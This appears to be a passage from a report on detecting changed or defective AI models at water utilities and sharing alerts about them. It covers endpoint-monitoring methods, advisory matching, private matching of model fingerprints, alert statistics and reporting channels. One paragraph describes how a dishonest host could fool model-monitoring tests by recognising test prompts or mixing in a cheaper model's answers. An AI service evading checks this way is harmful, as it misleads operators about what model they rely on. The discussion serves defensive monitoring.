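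Language models are harder to test because they often answer the same question differently each time. Recent studies therefore compare the distributions of many answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a system called Stability Monitor that sends a fixed set of prompts, 800 requests in total, and converts each short answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. If *X* and *X′* are random answers from the first round, and *Y* and *Y′* from the second, the system computes for each prompt

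2·E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X′*‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y′*‖

where E means the average and ‖·‖ the distance between two vectors. This is the typical distance between the rounds minus the typical distances within them, so it is close to zero if nothing has changed. The system adds up the results for all prompts. It then pools the answers to each prompt and splits them at random many times. If random splits rarely produce a total as large as the real one, the model has probably changed. The system accumulates this evidence over successive rounds before it raises an alarm.

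Leshin and colleagues tested five kinds of change on models they ran themselves, with a check every hour. The system detected four at the next check: a different model family, a newer version, different software for running the model, and compression from 16 to 8 bits. A small change in temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, took 18 checks to detect. They give no overall false-alarm rate, though the system raised only one alarm per change and none beforehand.

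Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Their method sends the single letter "x" and requests one token, a word or piece of a word. It averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens over several requests, then measures how far these averages have moved. They tested it on 290 altered versions of five models and scored it by AUC, the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The method reached 0.915, compared with 0.878 and 0.670 for two established alternatives, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year instead of $332 and $146. However, only 23% of the hosted models they could reach returned the probabilities the method needs.

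*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that needs only the model's answers. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely answer. At the lowest temperature setting, a model normally gives the same token every time, so a slight change to its weights goes unnoticed. On a border input, the same change can make the model settle permanently on one of the tied tokens. Hourly checks with this method cost $2.20 a year and reached an AUC of 0.9, while the next-best method of this type cost $67 and reached 0.88.

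Border inputs also make false alarms hard to avoid. If an unchanged model has two equally likely answers, three samples will all show the same one a quarter of the time (2 × 1/8), which looks like a change. Chauvin and colleagues therefore average over five prompts. In live monitoring, they counted a change only if the average difference stayed below a threshold for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. Such rules are needed even with an AUC of 0.9, because hourly checks with a false-alarm rate of just 1% would produce about 88 false alarms over the 8,760 hours in a year.

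Tracking probabilities on 189 hosted models for more than four months turned up 37 suspected changes. Nobody could confirm them, because two hosts declined to give details and two others did not reply. The border-input method flagged 8 of 53 hosted models as possibly changed in 23 days. A host's public changelog directly confirms one of these changes, which shows that the host had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different model.

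The probability study found no changes in 19 OpenAI models, which seems to conflict with Ristea and Mavroudis's finding that OpenAI's identifiers were unstable. The studies covered different models and periods, which may explain the difference, but it is also plausible that identifiers change when a host alters its servers, even if the model's answers barely change. If so, an operator who treated every new identifier as a new model would retest far too often. Alarms based on a model's behaviour can also have harmless causes. When Stability Monitor flagged a change at one host, the host traced it to a move to different hardware after a machine failed.

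All three methods were built for language models, and none of these experiments involved a model that advises on pumps. The methods are also better at detecting a change at one service than at finding the same model at two sites. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) points out that tracking border inputs shows that a service has changed since tracking began, but not which model it started with. Stability Monitor would correctly report a compressed copy of a model as different, so finding such copies requires a less sensitive test. LLMmap, an earlier method, was designed to ignore small changes and identify the closest known model, but it can recognise only models in its reference collection.

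A dishonest host could also cheat by recognising test questions and answering them with the original model, or by mixing that model's answers with those of a cheaper one (Cai, Shi and colleagues, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, 2025). Ordinary unannounced updates are probably a greater risk to utilities, but a test reused for years is easy to recognise.

The most useful test inputs for a warning are often the readings that produced the bad advice. Another utility can run them through its own model and see whether that model also gives bad advice. This works for compressed copies and hosted models, and nobody has to identify the model first. It requires the first utility to have saved the readings and be willing to share them.

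### Matching advisories against an inventory

Suppliers can publish security advisories in the Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF), a machine-readable format. A Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement gives a product's status for a particular weakness as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation. Suppliers can publish VEX statements in CSAF or other formats.

Suppose a supplier finds a weakness in a software library that ten of its products contain. A search of SBOMs would flag all ten. If three never use the faulty part, the supplier can mark those three "not affected" and give the reason, which saves their operators needless work.

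An operator's software would match an advisory roughly like this:

1. It builds an inventory from the SBOMs for each site, with product names, versions, identifiers and hashes.
2. It downloads new advisories from suppliers and reads the list of products in each.
3. It compares hashes and formal identifiers first, because these are the most precise, and then names and version ranges.
4. For each match it reads the status and any remedy, and alerts staff if the product is affected or still under investigation.
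5. Staff decide what to do at each site.

Finding no match is reassuring only if the inventory is complete. CISA and its partners want SBOMs complete enough that a recipient can rule out a newly reported vulnerability when the affected component isn't listed. For AI, an "unknown" model hash or a missing lineage entry undermines that conclusion, so the software should report such a gap as unresolved, not as a negative result.

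CSAF lets a supplier use its own tracking number instead of a CVE identifier, so the pump supplier could describe a defect that no attacker can exploit. This would go beyond the format's security purpose, and some operators' software may ignore entries without a CVE. A supplier can also declare version 4.2 affected, but will probably have to explain in text for a person to read if the defect appears only at some settings, such as those below a certain threshold.

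### Three utilities in the pump case

Suppose the first utility finds that version 4.2 advises running a pump against a closed valve when the water temperature falls below 2 °C. It saves 20 sets of readings that produced this advice and sends them to three other utilities, along with the fingerprint of its model. The values below are invented, and the hashes are shortened.

| | First utility | Utility A | Utility B | Utility C |
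|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product label | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 Compact |
| Weights hash | 7c1e | 7c1e | 7c1e | e05b |
| Preprocessing hash | a904 | a904 | a904 | a904 |
| Settings hash | 3b7f | 3b7f | 91d2 | 3b7f |
| Recorded parent | none | none | none | 7c1e |
| Bad advice in 20 tests | 20 | 20 | 0 | 17 |

Utility A has an exact match, so it can assume it has the defect before running the tests. It should consider an interim measure, such as switching off the AI feature before the next frost. The tests mainly confirm that nobody overlooked a relevant part of the system.

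Utility B runs the same weights with different settings. Its integrator set the system to replace any temperature below 3 °C with 3 °C, so the model never receives the readings that trigger the defect. The defect is still in the weights and would appear if someone removed that limit. Utility B should therefore keep the setting, record why it matters, and still install the fix when one is available. Without this explanation, 20 clean tests would be weaker evidence than they seem, because even a random sample of 20 cold conditions with no failures would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 14%.

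Utility C runs a compressed copy of the model, made for a small controller. Comparing weights hashes would wrongly clear this copy, and an advisory that lists only version 4.2 might not match "4.2 Compact" either. The lineage entry traces the copy to 7c1e, and the tests show that it has inherited most of the problem. The tests would have revealed the problem even if the supplier had withheld the lineage. Utility C therefore needs the warning as much as utility A.

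### Keeping fingerprints confidential

A model's hash can reveal which version a site runs, even though nobody can reconstruct the model from it. Anyone who has version 4.2, including every other customer, can compute its hash and keep it in a table. When a utility sends 7c1e to a mailing list, it therefore reveals that it runs version 4.2. A list of such utilities would be very valuable to an attacker who knows a weakness in that version, and a sector body that collected everyone's fingerprints would hold that list.

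Hashes of settings can reveal even more. If a file contains only one pressure limit, between 0.1 and 20.0 bar in steps of 0.1, there are 200 possible files. An outsider who knows the format can hash all 200 in a moment and find the one that matches. Test inputs are also sensitive because they record how a plant operates.

The easiest remedy is for the sector body to send the defective model's fingerprint to its members, who each search their own inventory. No utility then has to reveal what it runs. However, the sector body doesn't learn how many sites are affected unless members report back, and every recipient learns which model is defective, perhaps before a fix exists.

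Private matching, or private set intersection, can hide both sides' information until there is a match. In one classic design, the parties first convert each fingerprint *x* into a number *H*(*x*) in a mathematical system where raising to a power is easy but working out which power someone used is not feasible. The utility picks a secret number *a* and the sector body picks a secret number *b*. They then proceed as follows:

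1. The utility sends *H*(*x*)^*a*. Without *a*, the sector body can't look this up in a table.
2. The sector body raises it to the power *b* and returns *H*(*x*)^*ab*.
3. The sector body also sends *H*(*y*)^*b* for the fingerprint *y* of each defective model on its list.
4. The utility raises each of these to the power *a*, which gives *H*(*y*)^*ba*. Because *ab* equals *ba*, this equals the result of step 2 exactly when *x* and *y* are the same.

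The utility learns whether its model is on the list but not what else is on it, and the sector body learns nothing about the utility's model. The mathematics is well established, but using it to compare models between plants is only a proposal.

Even then, the method can't stop someone from asking about models they don't run. There may be only a few dozen versions of pump software on the market, so a dishonest member could submit the hash of each one and find out which is defective. The sector body can limit the number of queries, though a utility with many sites may have good reason to make dozens. Private matching also finds only exact matches. It would find a match for utility A, and for utility B if the parties compared weights separately from settings. Utility C runs a compressed copy, so it would find a match only if it also submitted the parent's hash from its lineage record. A supplier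 that withholds lineage to protect trade secrets therefore prevents customers from checking discreetly whether a warning applies to them.

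## What an anomaly alert contains and when to send one

An anomaly is an observation that differs from what staff expect and may or may not point to a defect. A utility can use a version fingerprint to find out who else runs its model, but first someone has to notice an anomaly and decide that other sites should hear about it. They then send those sites an anomaly alert, usually before anyone knows the cause. An alarm, by contrast, is a signal that a model or controller raises inside one plant.

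### What operators can observe and log

Operators can seldom see why a model gave its advice, but they can record its inputs, its outputs and how staff respond. Unusual inputs, such as water colder than anything in the training data, are an early sign of trouble even if the advice still looks sensible. Staff overrides are useful because each one records an experienced person's disagreement, but the number of overrides is ambiguous. A rise may mean that the model has got worse or that a sceptical supervisor has joined the shift, and a low number may only mean that staff have stopped checking.

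A sensor that the model doesn't use provides a more independent check. In the December 2025 joint guidance, CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check AI output against vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. If version 4.2 shows a pump running smoothly but a technician can hear it rattling, the model or its input is probably wrong.

In their guidance, the agencies ask operators to list every AI component and everything that relies on one, and to log inputs and outputs with timestamps. The log should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines, so that investigators can tell which decisions came from it. Operators should also define a known good state and limits for safe behaviour, so that staff know when to restore a backup. The agencies' examples of what to log omit overrides and the model's version, but operators should record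 both, because otherwise nobody can later tell which version gave the advice or whether it was overridden.

For a system that predicts maintenance, the agencies suggest statistical process control, which means measuring how much a quantity normally varies and flagging values outside that range. The method also works for counting how often staff override the system's recommendations. Suppose staff at one utility normally override 2% of hourly recommendations. In 1,000 hours they would override 20 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 4.4. A common limit is three standard deviations above the average, here about 33, so the 34th override would prompt a closer look. Engineers should calculate the average from a fixed period of normal operation. If they keep recalculating it from recent data, slow drift will move the limit too.

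CISA and its partners also want operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults. Suppose version 4.2 also raises an alarm when it predicts a pump failure, and the supplier states a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 hours. If a real fault occurs once in 10,000 hours and the model catches nine in ten, there will be on average 10 false alarms and 0.9 real ones in that time. About 92% of alarms are then false, even though the model meets the supplier's stated rate. A single false alarm therefore doesn't justify an alert to other utilities, but a change in the false alarm rate may.

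### The fields of an alert

No sector has an agreed form for alerts about a model's behaviour, so the fields below are a proposal. The affected version and interim advice come from security advisories, and the audience label comes from the Traffic Light Protocol. The other fields give what a reader needs to judge a model. The entries describe the invented frost defect at the first utility in the pump case.

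| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Version 4.2, weights 7c1e, preprocessing a904, settings 3b7f |
| Operating conditions | Water below 2 °C, one of three pumps running |
| Expected behaviour | Open the valve before starting the pump |
| Observed behaviour | Advice to run the pump against a closed valve, in 20 of 20 replays |
| Consequence | Staff rejected the advice; the pump could have overheated |
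| Confidence | High that the advice is wrong, unknown whether other sites are affected |
| Interim measure | Ignore the model's advice below 5 °C and use the fixed schedule |
| Permitted audience | TLP:AMBER; recipients may also show it to their supplier |

An alert should rate confidence in what happened separately from confidence in the cause, because the sender can be certain that something happened without knowing why. If an alert is labeled "model defect, high confidence", readers may stop looking for a bad sensor. Counts are better than adjectives, but they need a denominator. "Five false alarms" means little until the reader knows whether they came in a week or a year. The alert should also give a date by which the sender will update or withdraw it.

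Raw logs are as sensitive as test inputs, so the sender should leave them out of widely read alerts and give them only to the investigators.

### Five false alarms at one site

If false alarms occur independently and at a steady rate, their number in a fixed period follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* alarms is e^−μ μ^*k* / *k*!, where μ is the expected number. At the supplier's stated rate, μ is 1 for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. The probability of five or more is then

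1 − e^−1 × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.0037

or about 0.37%. A utility that sees five has good reason to be suspicious. But 40 utilities run the model, and the probability that at least one of them sees five or more is 1 − (1 − 0.0037)^40, or about 14%. If every site checks its count every 1,000 hours, the group will produce about 1.3 such cases a year by luck alone. A sector body that hears only from the unlucky site could easily mistake this for a defect.

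The 0.37% is the chance of seeing five or more alarms if nothing is wrong, which is easy to misread as the chance that nothing is wrong. Suppose that in 1% of six-week periods a site's model has a defect that triples its false alarms, raising the chance of five or more to 18%. Out of 10,000 periods, 100 would involve the defect, and about 18 of those would reach five alarms. About 36 of the other 9,900 would reach five by chance. Only a third of the sites that reach five would then have a defective model. That is ample reason to investigate, but it doesn't justify telling 39 utilities that version 4.2 is broken.

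### What 40 sites can see together

Suppose the false-alarm rate rises by half at every site, from 1 to 1.5 per 1,000 hours. Few sites would notice this on their own. Together, the 40 sites run the model for 40,000 hours in the same six weeks, so they should expect 40 false alarms at the stated rate and 60 at the higher one.

| Result in 1,000 hours | Chance at the stated rate | Chance if the rate is 50% higher everywhere |
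|---|---|---|
| Five or more at one chosen site | 0.37% | 1.9% |
| Five or more at any of the 40 sites | 14% | 53% |
| 60 or more at all sites together | 0.19% | 52% |

Adding up the sites' counts detects the rise about as often as waiting for any one site to reach five, but produces about one-seventieth as many false alarms. A single utility would have to monitor for more than four and a half years to collect as many hours.

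The total can be normal even when a single plant has a problem, so the sector body should also monitor each site, with a stricter limit. At the stated rate, the probability that at least one of the 40 sites has a count of seven or more is about 0.33%.

Pooling also requires counts from sites with nothing to report. In an ordinary six weeks, about three of the 40 utilities will have three or more false alarms by chance. If only those three report, the average will be about 3.3 false alarms per 1,000 hours, more than three times the stated rate, even though the model is working as promised.

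### When sites go wrong together

These probabilities assume that a false alarm at one site doesn't make one at another site more likely. That assumption fails for sites that share a model, a climate or a brand of sensor. In the extreme case, every triggering event sets off a false alarm at all 40 sites, so two events in six weeks produce 80 alarms. The chance of two or more events in that time is 1 − 2/e, or about 26%. A total of 60 or more alarms would then occur in about one six-week period in four, instead of one in 500.

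Milder dependence also makes high totals more likely. If the counts at every pair of sites have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the total is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9 times as large as it would be with independent sites, and the chance of 60 or more alarms rises from 0.19% to roughly 8%. The sector body can check for dependence by comparing the variance of the weekly alarm totals with their average. The two should be close if alarms are independent and arrive at a steady rate. A much larger variance means that alarms arrive in clusters.

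A cluster is often what a warning system should find, because a defect shared by all copies of a model would cause one. A cold snap that damages pumps or a batch of bad pressure sensors could cause one too. Comparing groups of sites helps to separate these causes. Suppose the sector body also has figures from utilities that run a competitor's model, which also normally produces one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The invented rates below show how the figures would differ depending on the cause.

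| Cause | Version 4.2, cold region | Version 4.2, mild region | Other model, cold region | Other model, mild region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The weather | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| The model, but only in the cold | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The frost defect would produce the pattern in the bottom row. An engineer who compared only cold sites with mild ones would blame the weather, and one who looked only at mild regions would conclude that the model was not at fault.

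The comparison fails if both products contain the same developer's model. It can be even harder to tell a faulty model from a faulty sensor. If the supplier sells version 4.2 together with its own pressure sensor, every site with the model also has the sensor, so counting won't show which is at fault. Engineers have to install a different sensor alongside the original at a few sites. If the readings differ, they can feed the second sensor's readings to an offline copy of the model and see whether its advice becomes sensible.

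Smaller groups also provide weaker evidence. Ten healthy sites should average 10 false alarms in total over six weeks. If the true rate is 50% higher, they will average 15, but ten healthy sites reach 15 or more by chance about 8% of the time. A tripled rate would still stand out.

### The case for early alerts

The best-known examples of warnings that didn't reach everyone who needed them come from aviation and nuclear power. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

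The nuclear example is closer to the pump case because the plants shared a supplier. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and staff misread the instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and escaped serious damage. An engineer at the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, urged the company to send its customers clearer instructions. The company had not done so by March 1979, when a similar sequence of events partly melted the core of another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island.

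Both industries then set up ways to report near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots and controllers voluntarily send it confidential reports, and analysts remove the names and warn whoever can correct an urgent hazard. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, and its staff screen reports from plants and pass on the important ones.

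The two accidents are persuasive but not representative, because people remember an unsent warning that would have saved lives and forget the many that would only have wasted time. Voluntary near-miss reports are also a selected sample, so they don't show how common a hazard is, just as the three unlucky utilities don't represent all 40.

### The case against too many alerts

The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) program shows what can happen when an alert system prioritizes speed and volume. CISA created it in 2016 so companies and agencies could automatically exchange signs of cyberattacks, such as suspicious network addresses, for free. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG) has audited it repeatedly.

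DHS OIG (2020) found that only 2 of 188 participants shared any indicators with CISA in 2017, and only 9 of 252 did in 2018. The auditors asked 17 participants about quality, and 11 said the indicators lacked the background they needed to choose a response. Five called the program effective or helpful.

Two years later, participants had similar complaints. According to DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing under the Cybersecurity Act* (2022), some had passed on unconfirmed information that set off false alarms in other organisations' security tools. The public feed listed harmless items as suspicious. Much of the material did not explain why an indicator was bad or whether it was still relevant. Some of the fields that could have supplied this context were restricted or optional.

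The number of alerts sent is a poor measure of how well a warning system works. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (DHS OIG, 2025) reports that the number of indicators shared through CISA's programme fell from 12 million in 2020 to about 800,000 in 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing. It recovered to 10 million in 2024, mainly because one company joined, and that company supplied 89% of the public collection. By then, participation had fallen from a peak of 304 organisations to 105.

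Alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings because too many of them are useless, is probably not the only reason for the decline. The auditors stress weak outreach and, in earlier years, a lack of staff. The private participants they interviewed in 2025 found the program useful, although only 10 of the 135 organisations they approached responded. But CISA has written that speed was the early priority and that users now value context and precision over volume. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC warned at a security conference in March 2026 that members would lose trust if automation lowered the quality of alerts.

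The risk of alert fatigue grows with the number of models a plant uses, even though an exchange about pump models would handle a few alerts a month rather than millions of indicators a year. If every site with five false alarms sent an alert to everyone, a plant with 50 models, each as widely installed as version 4.2, would receive about 64 alerts a year caused by chance alone.

### Matching the audience to the evidence

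The near-miss systems and AIS differ in one important way: analysts read a pilot's report before it reaches other pilots, whereas AIS passed on much of its material unvetted. An operator can therefore report early without broadcasting early. A workable rule for the pump case would be:

1. If a repeat could injure someone or cut off supply, one observation is enough. The utility warns every site with the same fingerprint at once and marks the alert as unconfirmed. Advice to run a pump against a closed valve probably qualifies.
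2. If the evidence is only an unusual count, the utility tells the sector body, which asks the other 39 sites for their counts, including zeros.
3. The sector body alerts everyone when a second site reproduces the behaviour or the pooled count passes its limit.
4. The sender corrects or withdraws the alert by the date it contains.

The rule delays the alert in the second case, though a week's delay matters little for a nuisance alarm. A sector body without engineers may not be able to apply the rule. The harm from a mistaken alert also depends heavily on the interim measure. Asking 39 utilities to check their logs for an hour takes 39 hours of work in total, which is worthwhile even if the alert is right only a third of the time. Asking them all to switch off a model that prevents burst pipes could do more harm than the suspected defect.

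The leaders and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked better sharing of information and incidents second in importance among AI security priorities but only sixth in cost-effectiveness. They were thinking mainly of AI companies, industry and government at large. Sharing may be cheaper for water utilities because they already have a sector body.

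### Alerts without names

Utilities may hesitate to admit that their pumps nearly failed, and some will fear liability for a mistaken alert. The main US protection for those who share cyber threat information is set to expire on December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Removing the sender's name is the obvious remedy, and CISA needs a private participant's consent before naming it to other federal agencies.

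If alerts are completely anonymous, however, nobody can ask the sender a question, and two alerts from one plant look like independent confirmation from two plants. If the sector body knows the plant's name and gives members only a code such as "site 17", it can follow up and avoid counting a site twice.

Details can identify a site even without its name. Among 40 utilities, perhaps only one draws from a mountain river and has exactly three pumps. The sector body can write "below 2 °C" instead of listing hourly temperatures, but this makes diagnosis harder for everyone else.

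Naming the sender can also encourage sharing. Denise Anderson, who heads the health sector's ISAC, recalled that in the early days of the financial ISAC, banks were reluctant to sign what they shared, which discouraged others. When members saw who was sharing, they shared more. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that senders should be able to choose whether to show their name on each alert.

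### STIX and TAXII

AIS uses two standards that sector bodies could reuse. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) is a language for writing alerts that software can read, and TAXII (Trusted Automated eXchange of Indicator Information) is the main way to send them securely. A TAXII server holds collections of STIX records, and members' software connects to it to fetch new records or add its own.

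A STIX alert consists of linked objects. In the pump case, a software object could record version 4.2 and a file object could hold the hash of its weights. A "course of action" object would contain the interim measure. Utility A could add a "sighting" to show it had seen the same thing, and a recipient can use an "opinion" to agree or disagree with the sender. The alert can also contain a confidence score and a Traffic Light Protocol label. The *STIX 2.1 Interoperability Test Document Version 1.0* from OASIS, the consortium that maintains both standards, includes tests of whether products can exchange confidence, sightings and courses of action, so support for these parts should be fairly common.

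The behaviour itself is difficult to describe in STIX. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) presents STIX as a way to understand and respond to computer-based attacks, and the observed facts it covers are about networks and computers. It has no object for an AI model, a sensor reading or an industrial process (its "process" object describes a running program). The water temperature and the expected advice would have to go into free text, which software can't compare between sites. A sighting can record how many times a site saw something, including zero, but it has no field for how many hours the site was watching, and the pooled calculation needs both numbers.

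Users can add fields through an extension definition, which OASIS now requires in place of older custom fields. A sector body could define one for model behaviour, with fields for operating conditions, expected output and hours observed, but it would help only if members' software recognised it.

*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, finds that AI safety and AI security need fundamentally different information, and it aims for a framework that covers much more than cybersecurity. A short framework record identifies a collection of incident reports, where it is, whom to contact and how to get access, so different communities can keep their own formats. A companion document specifies a common incident record based on work by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both records were designed for incidents,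 so they may not suit an anomaly that has harmed nobody very well.

Small utilities may not be able to use any of these formats directly. The 2022 audit of AIS found that smaller organisations could send reports by email but lacked the staff and tools to convert them into the required format. A sector body could give them a web form with the eight fields and convert the reports itself.

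## The bodies that receive and pass on reports

The first utility in the pump case now has a complete alert about version 4.2's advice to run a pump against a closed valve in cold water. Where the utility should send the alert depends on whether anyone could exploit the defect, so this section uses two versions of the alert. The frost report describes only what staff saw, with no attacker involved. The spoofing report adds a discovery, invented for illustration, that anyone on the plant's network can send the model a false temperature of 1 °C and trigger the same advice in midsummer.

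The supplier is the obvious first recipient of either report because it can fix the model and knows its customers. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people to keep reporting bugs to suppliers first, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). But the supplier may not pass the report on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same vulnerability. A pump supplier has the same commercial reason not to share reports with its competitors.

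### Sector ISACs

A sector ISAC suits the frost report best. ISACs say they cover all hazards, so the lack of an attacker should not matter, and many of the readers run pumps. WaterISAC's analysts would see the report first and could forward it to members as far as the report's Traffic Light Protocol label allows.

Utilities that have not joined WaterISAC may never see the warning. A power company that runs the same developer's model will not see it either, unless WaterISAC passes the report to another ISAC. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* describes robust sharing between ISACs through their National Council. The IT-ISAC, which serves technology companies, also has its own forums for AI threats, but the paper's examples concern attackers who use AI, so it is unclear how those forums would handle a report about cold water.

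Unlike WaterISAC, the Electricity ISAC (E-ISAC) is part of a regulator, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which enforces reliability standards on the grid. A power company might fear that a report about its faulty model would reach the people who can penalise it, so the corporation keeps the E-ISAC separate from its enforcement staff.

Local governments, which own many water utilities, also have the Multi-State ISAC. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) reports that states and localities are now more responsible for their own defences because federal support for that ISAC has changed. A significant share of local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees. A utility with so few security staff can send a frost report but may not have time to replay someone else's test readings.

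### CISA's AI playbook

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 as a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI security incidents and vulnerabilities. Reports go to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which CISA works with companies and other governments. The playbook is for organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, and CISA accepts reports from organisations outside the JCDC, so a water utility can report this way.

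CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) excludes AI safety topics, which it defines as "risks to human life, health, property, or the environment", and tells organisations to handle them through their own procedures. The frost report is therefore out of scope, although those risks matter most in a plant. The spoofing report should still qualify because it concerns a security weakness, even though that weakness could cause physical harm.

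CISA's checklist suits a model better than most security forms do. It covers the model's name, version, task, architecture and source, the software and hardware configuration around it, the sender's level of confidence, and whether anyone has confirmed malicious activity. It lists hashes only as evidence of an attack, so the utility would have to add the hash of the weights unprompted. CISA accepts incomplete reports.

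CISA's staff then check the information, remove identifying details and add context. Within the limits of the Traffic Light Protocol label, they may share the result with industry, federal, state and local agencies, and foreign partners. The spoofing report could therefore reach organizations well beyond WaterISAC's members. If it contains an unpublished way to exploit the weakness, CISA wants the sender to submit that part through its vulnerability reporting system instead.

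How well this route works today is uncertain. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should restaff CISA and rebuild its relationships. According to the same article, the Trump administration has hollowed out the agency, and many of its partnerships with infrastructure operators are frozen. In *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*, Geller (2026) quotes the acting chief as wanting "people that can pivot from day to day". Generalists can move to wherever a crisis is, but they are less likely than sector specialists to know what a closed valve does to a running pump. CISA is also missing from the White House's new AI task force. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reports experts' view that the group could have trouble working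 with infrastructure operators because of CISA's absence.

### CERT/CC and the two VINCE platforms

Since 2020, researchers and suppliers have coordinated disclosure on VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), which CERT/CC hosts and CISA sponsors. On September 17, 2026, CISA launched a successor, VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*).

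For now, there are two places to report. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, people can still contact CERT/CC through the old platform, but since November 17 all reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT. A utility that uses an old bookmark to report to CISA may therefore get no response.

CERT/CC's form has fields for the product name, the version tested, a technical description of up to 20,000 characters, and the access or other conditions an attacker needs. The spoofing report can list access to the plant's network in that last field, but the frost report has nothing suitable to put there, and an analyst could reasonably conclude that it doesn't describe a vulnerability. The form has no field for a hash, so the fingerprint has to go into the description. The form accepts a single attachment of up to 10 MB, which would easily hold the 20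 sets of readings but might not hold the model.

Kendall Bean leads the team at Idaho National Laboratory that supports CISA's disclosure work. Bean (2026), in *Insights into the CVD Process*, describes what happens to such a report:

1. Staff check whether the finding is new by searching existing CVE identifiers, old cases and past publications.
2. If it is, they catalogue it and open a case.
3. An analyst connects the supplier with the person who reported the problem and helps them correspond.

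The check for novelty could miss that two products use the same model, which matters a great deal for AI. If a competitor sells the model under another name, a search for the pump supplier's product may not find the competitor's case. Lineage records would help only if someone attached them to both reports.

While the case is open, normally only the reporter, the analysts and the supplier can see it. The other 39 utilities hear about the problem when someone publishes an advisory. The delay protects them from attackers, who would learn of the weakness at the same time if the utilities were told earlier, but a utility that relies on this route alone has not warned its peers.

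CERT/CC lets reporters use a pseudonym and shares their contact details with suppliers unless they object. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, written for the old platform, allows accounts with an unidentifiable email address but warns that anonymity limits how far a reporter can take part in discussions. This could be a serious drawback when the defect is in a model, because engineers may need to ask for more readings several times before they find the cause.

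### Whether Gold Eagle accepts defects in AI models

Gold Eagle is a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI tools discover. President Trump ordered its creation on June 2, 2026, and the White House launched it on July 14. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury Department houses it, with support from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, the order also gives seats to the National Cyber Director and the director of the National Security Agency.

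AI tools now find bugs faster than people can check them. Gold Eagle uses automation to remove duplicates and false findings and to rank the rest by urgency. A spokesman for CERT/CC's parent institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take in the reports and that CERT/CC would receive the prioritised ones for possible coordinated disclosure. He said this a month before VINCE-NT replaced the old platform for CISA's cases.

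Nothing the government has published indicates that Gold Eagle accepts reports of defects in AI models. The executive order refers to "software vulnerabilities", and the White House launch statement (2026) discusses only cyber vulnerabilities. Both describe AI as the tool that finds the vulnerabilities. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, quotes CISA guidance that people should continue to use VINCE for traditional vulnerability disclosure, and adds that active incidents should go through the existing incident channels.

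None of these texts expressly excludes models either, so the boundary has to be inferred:

- If an AI tool finds a bug in the code that prepares sensor readings for version 4.2, the bug should qualify like any other software vulnerability.
- The frost report almost certainly does not qualify, because it describes bad advice that no attacker can use.
- The spoofing report came from a technician, so it belongs in VINCE or VINCE-NT. Had an AI tool found the same weakness, Gold Eagle might accept it, since a system that trusts any temperature reading on the network has a software problem as well as a model problem.

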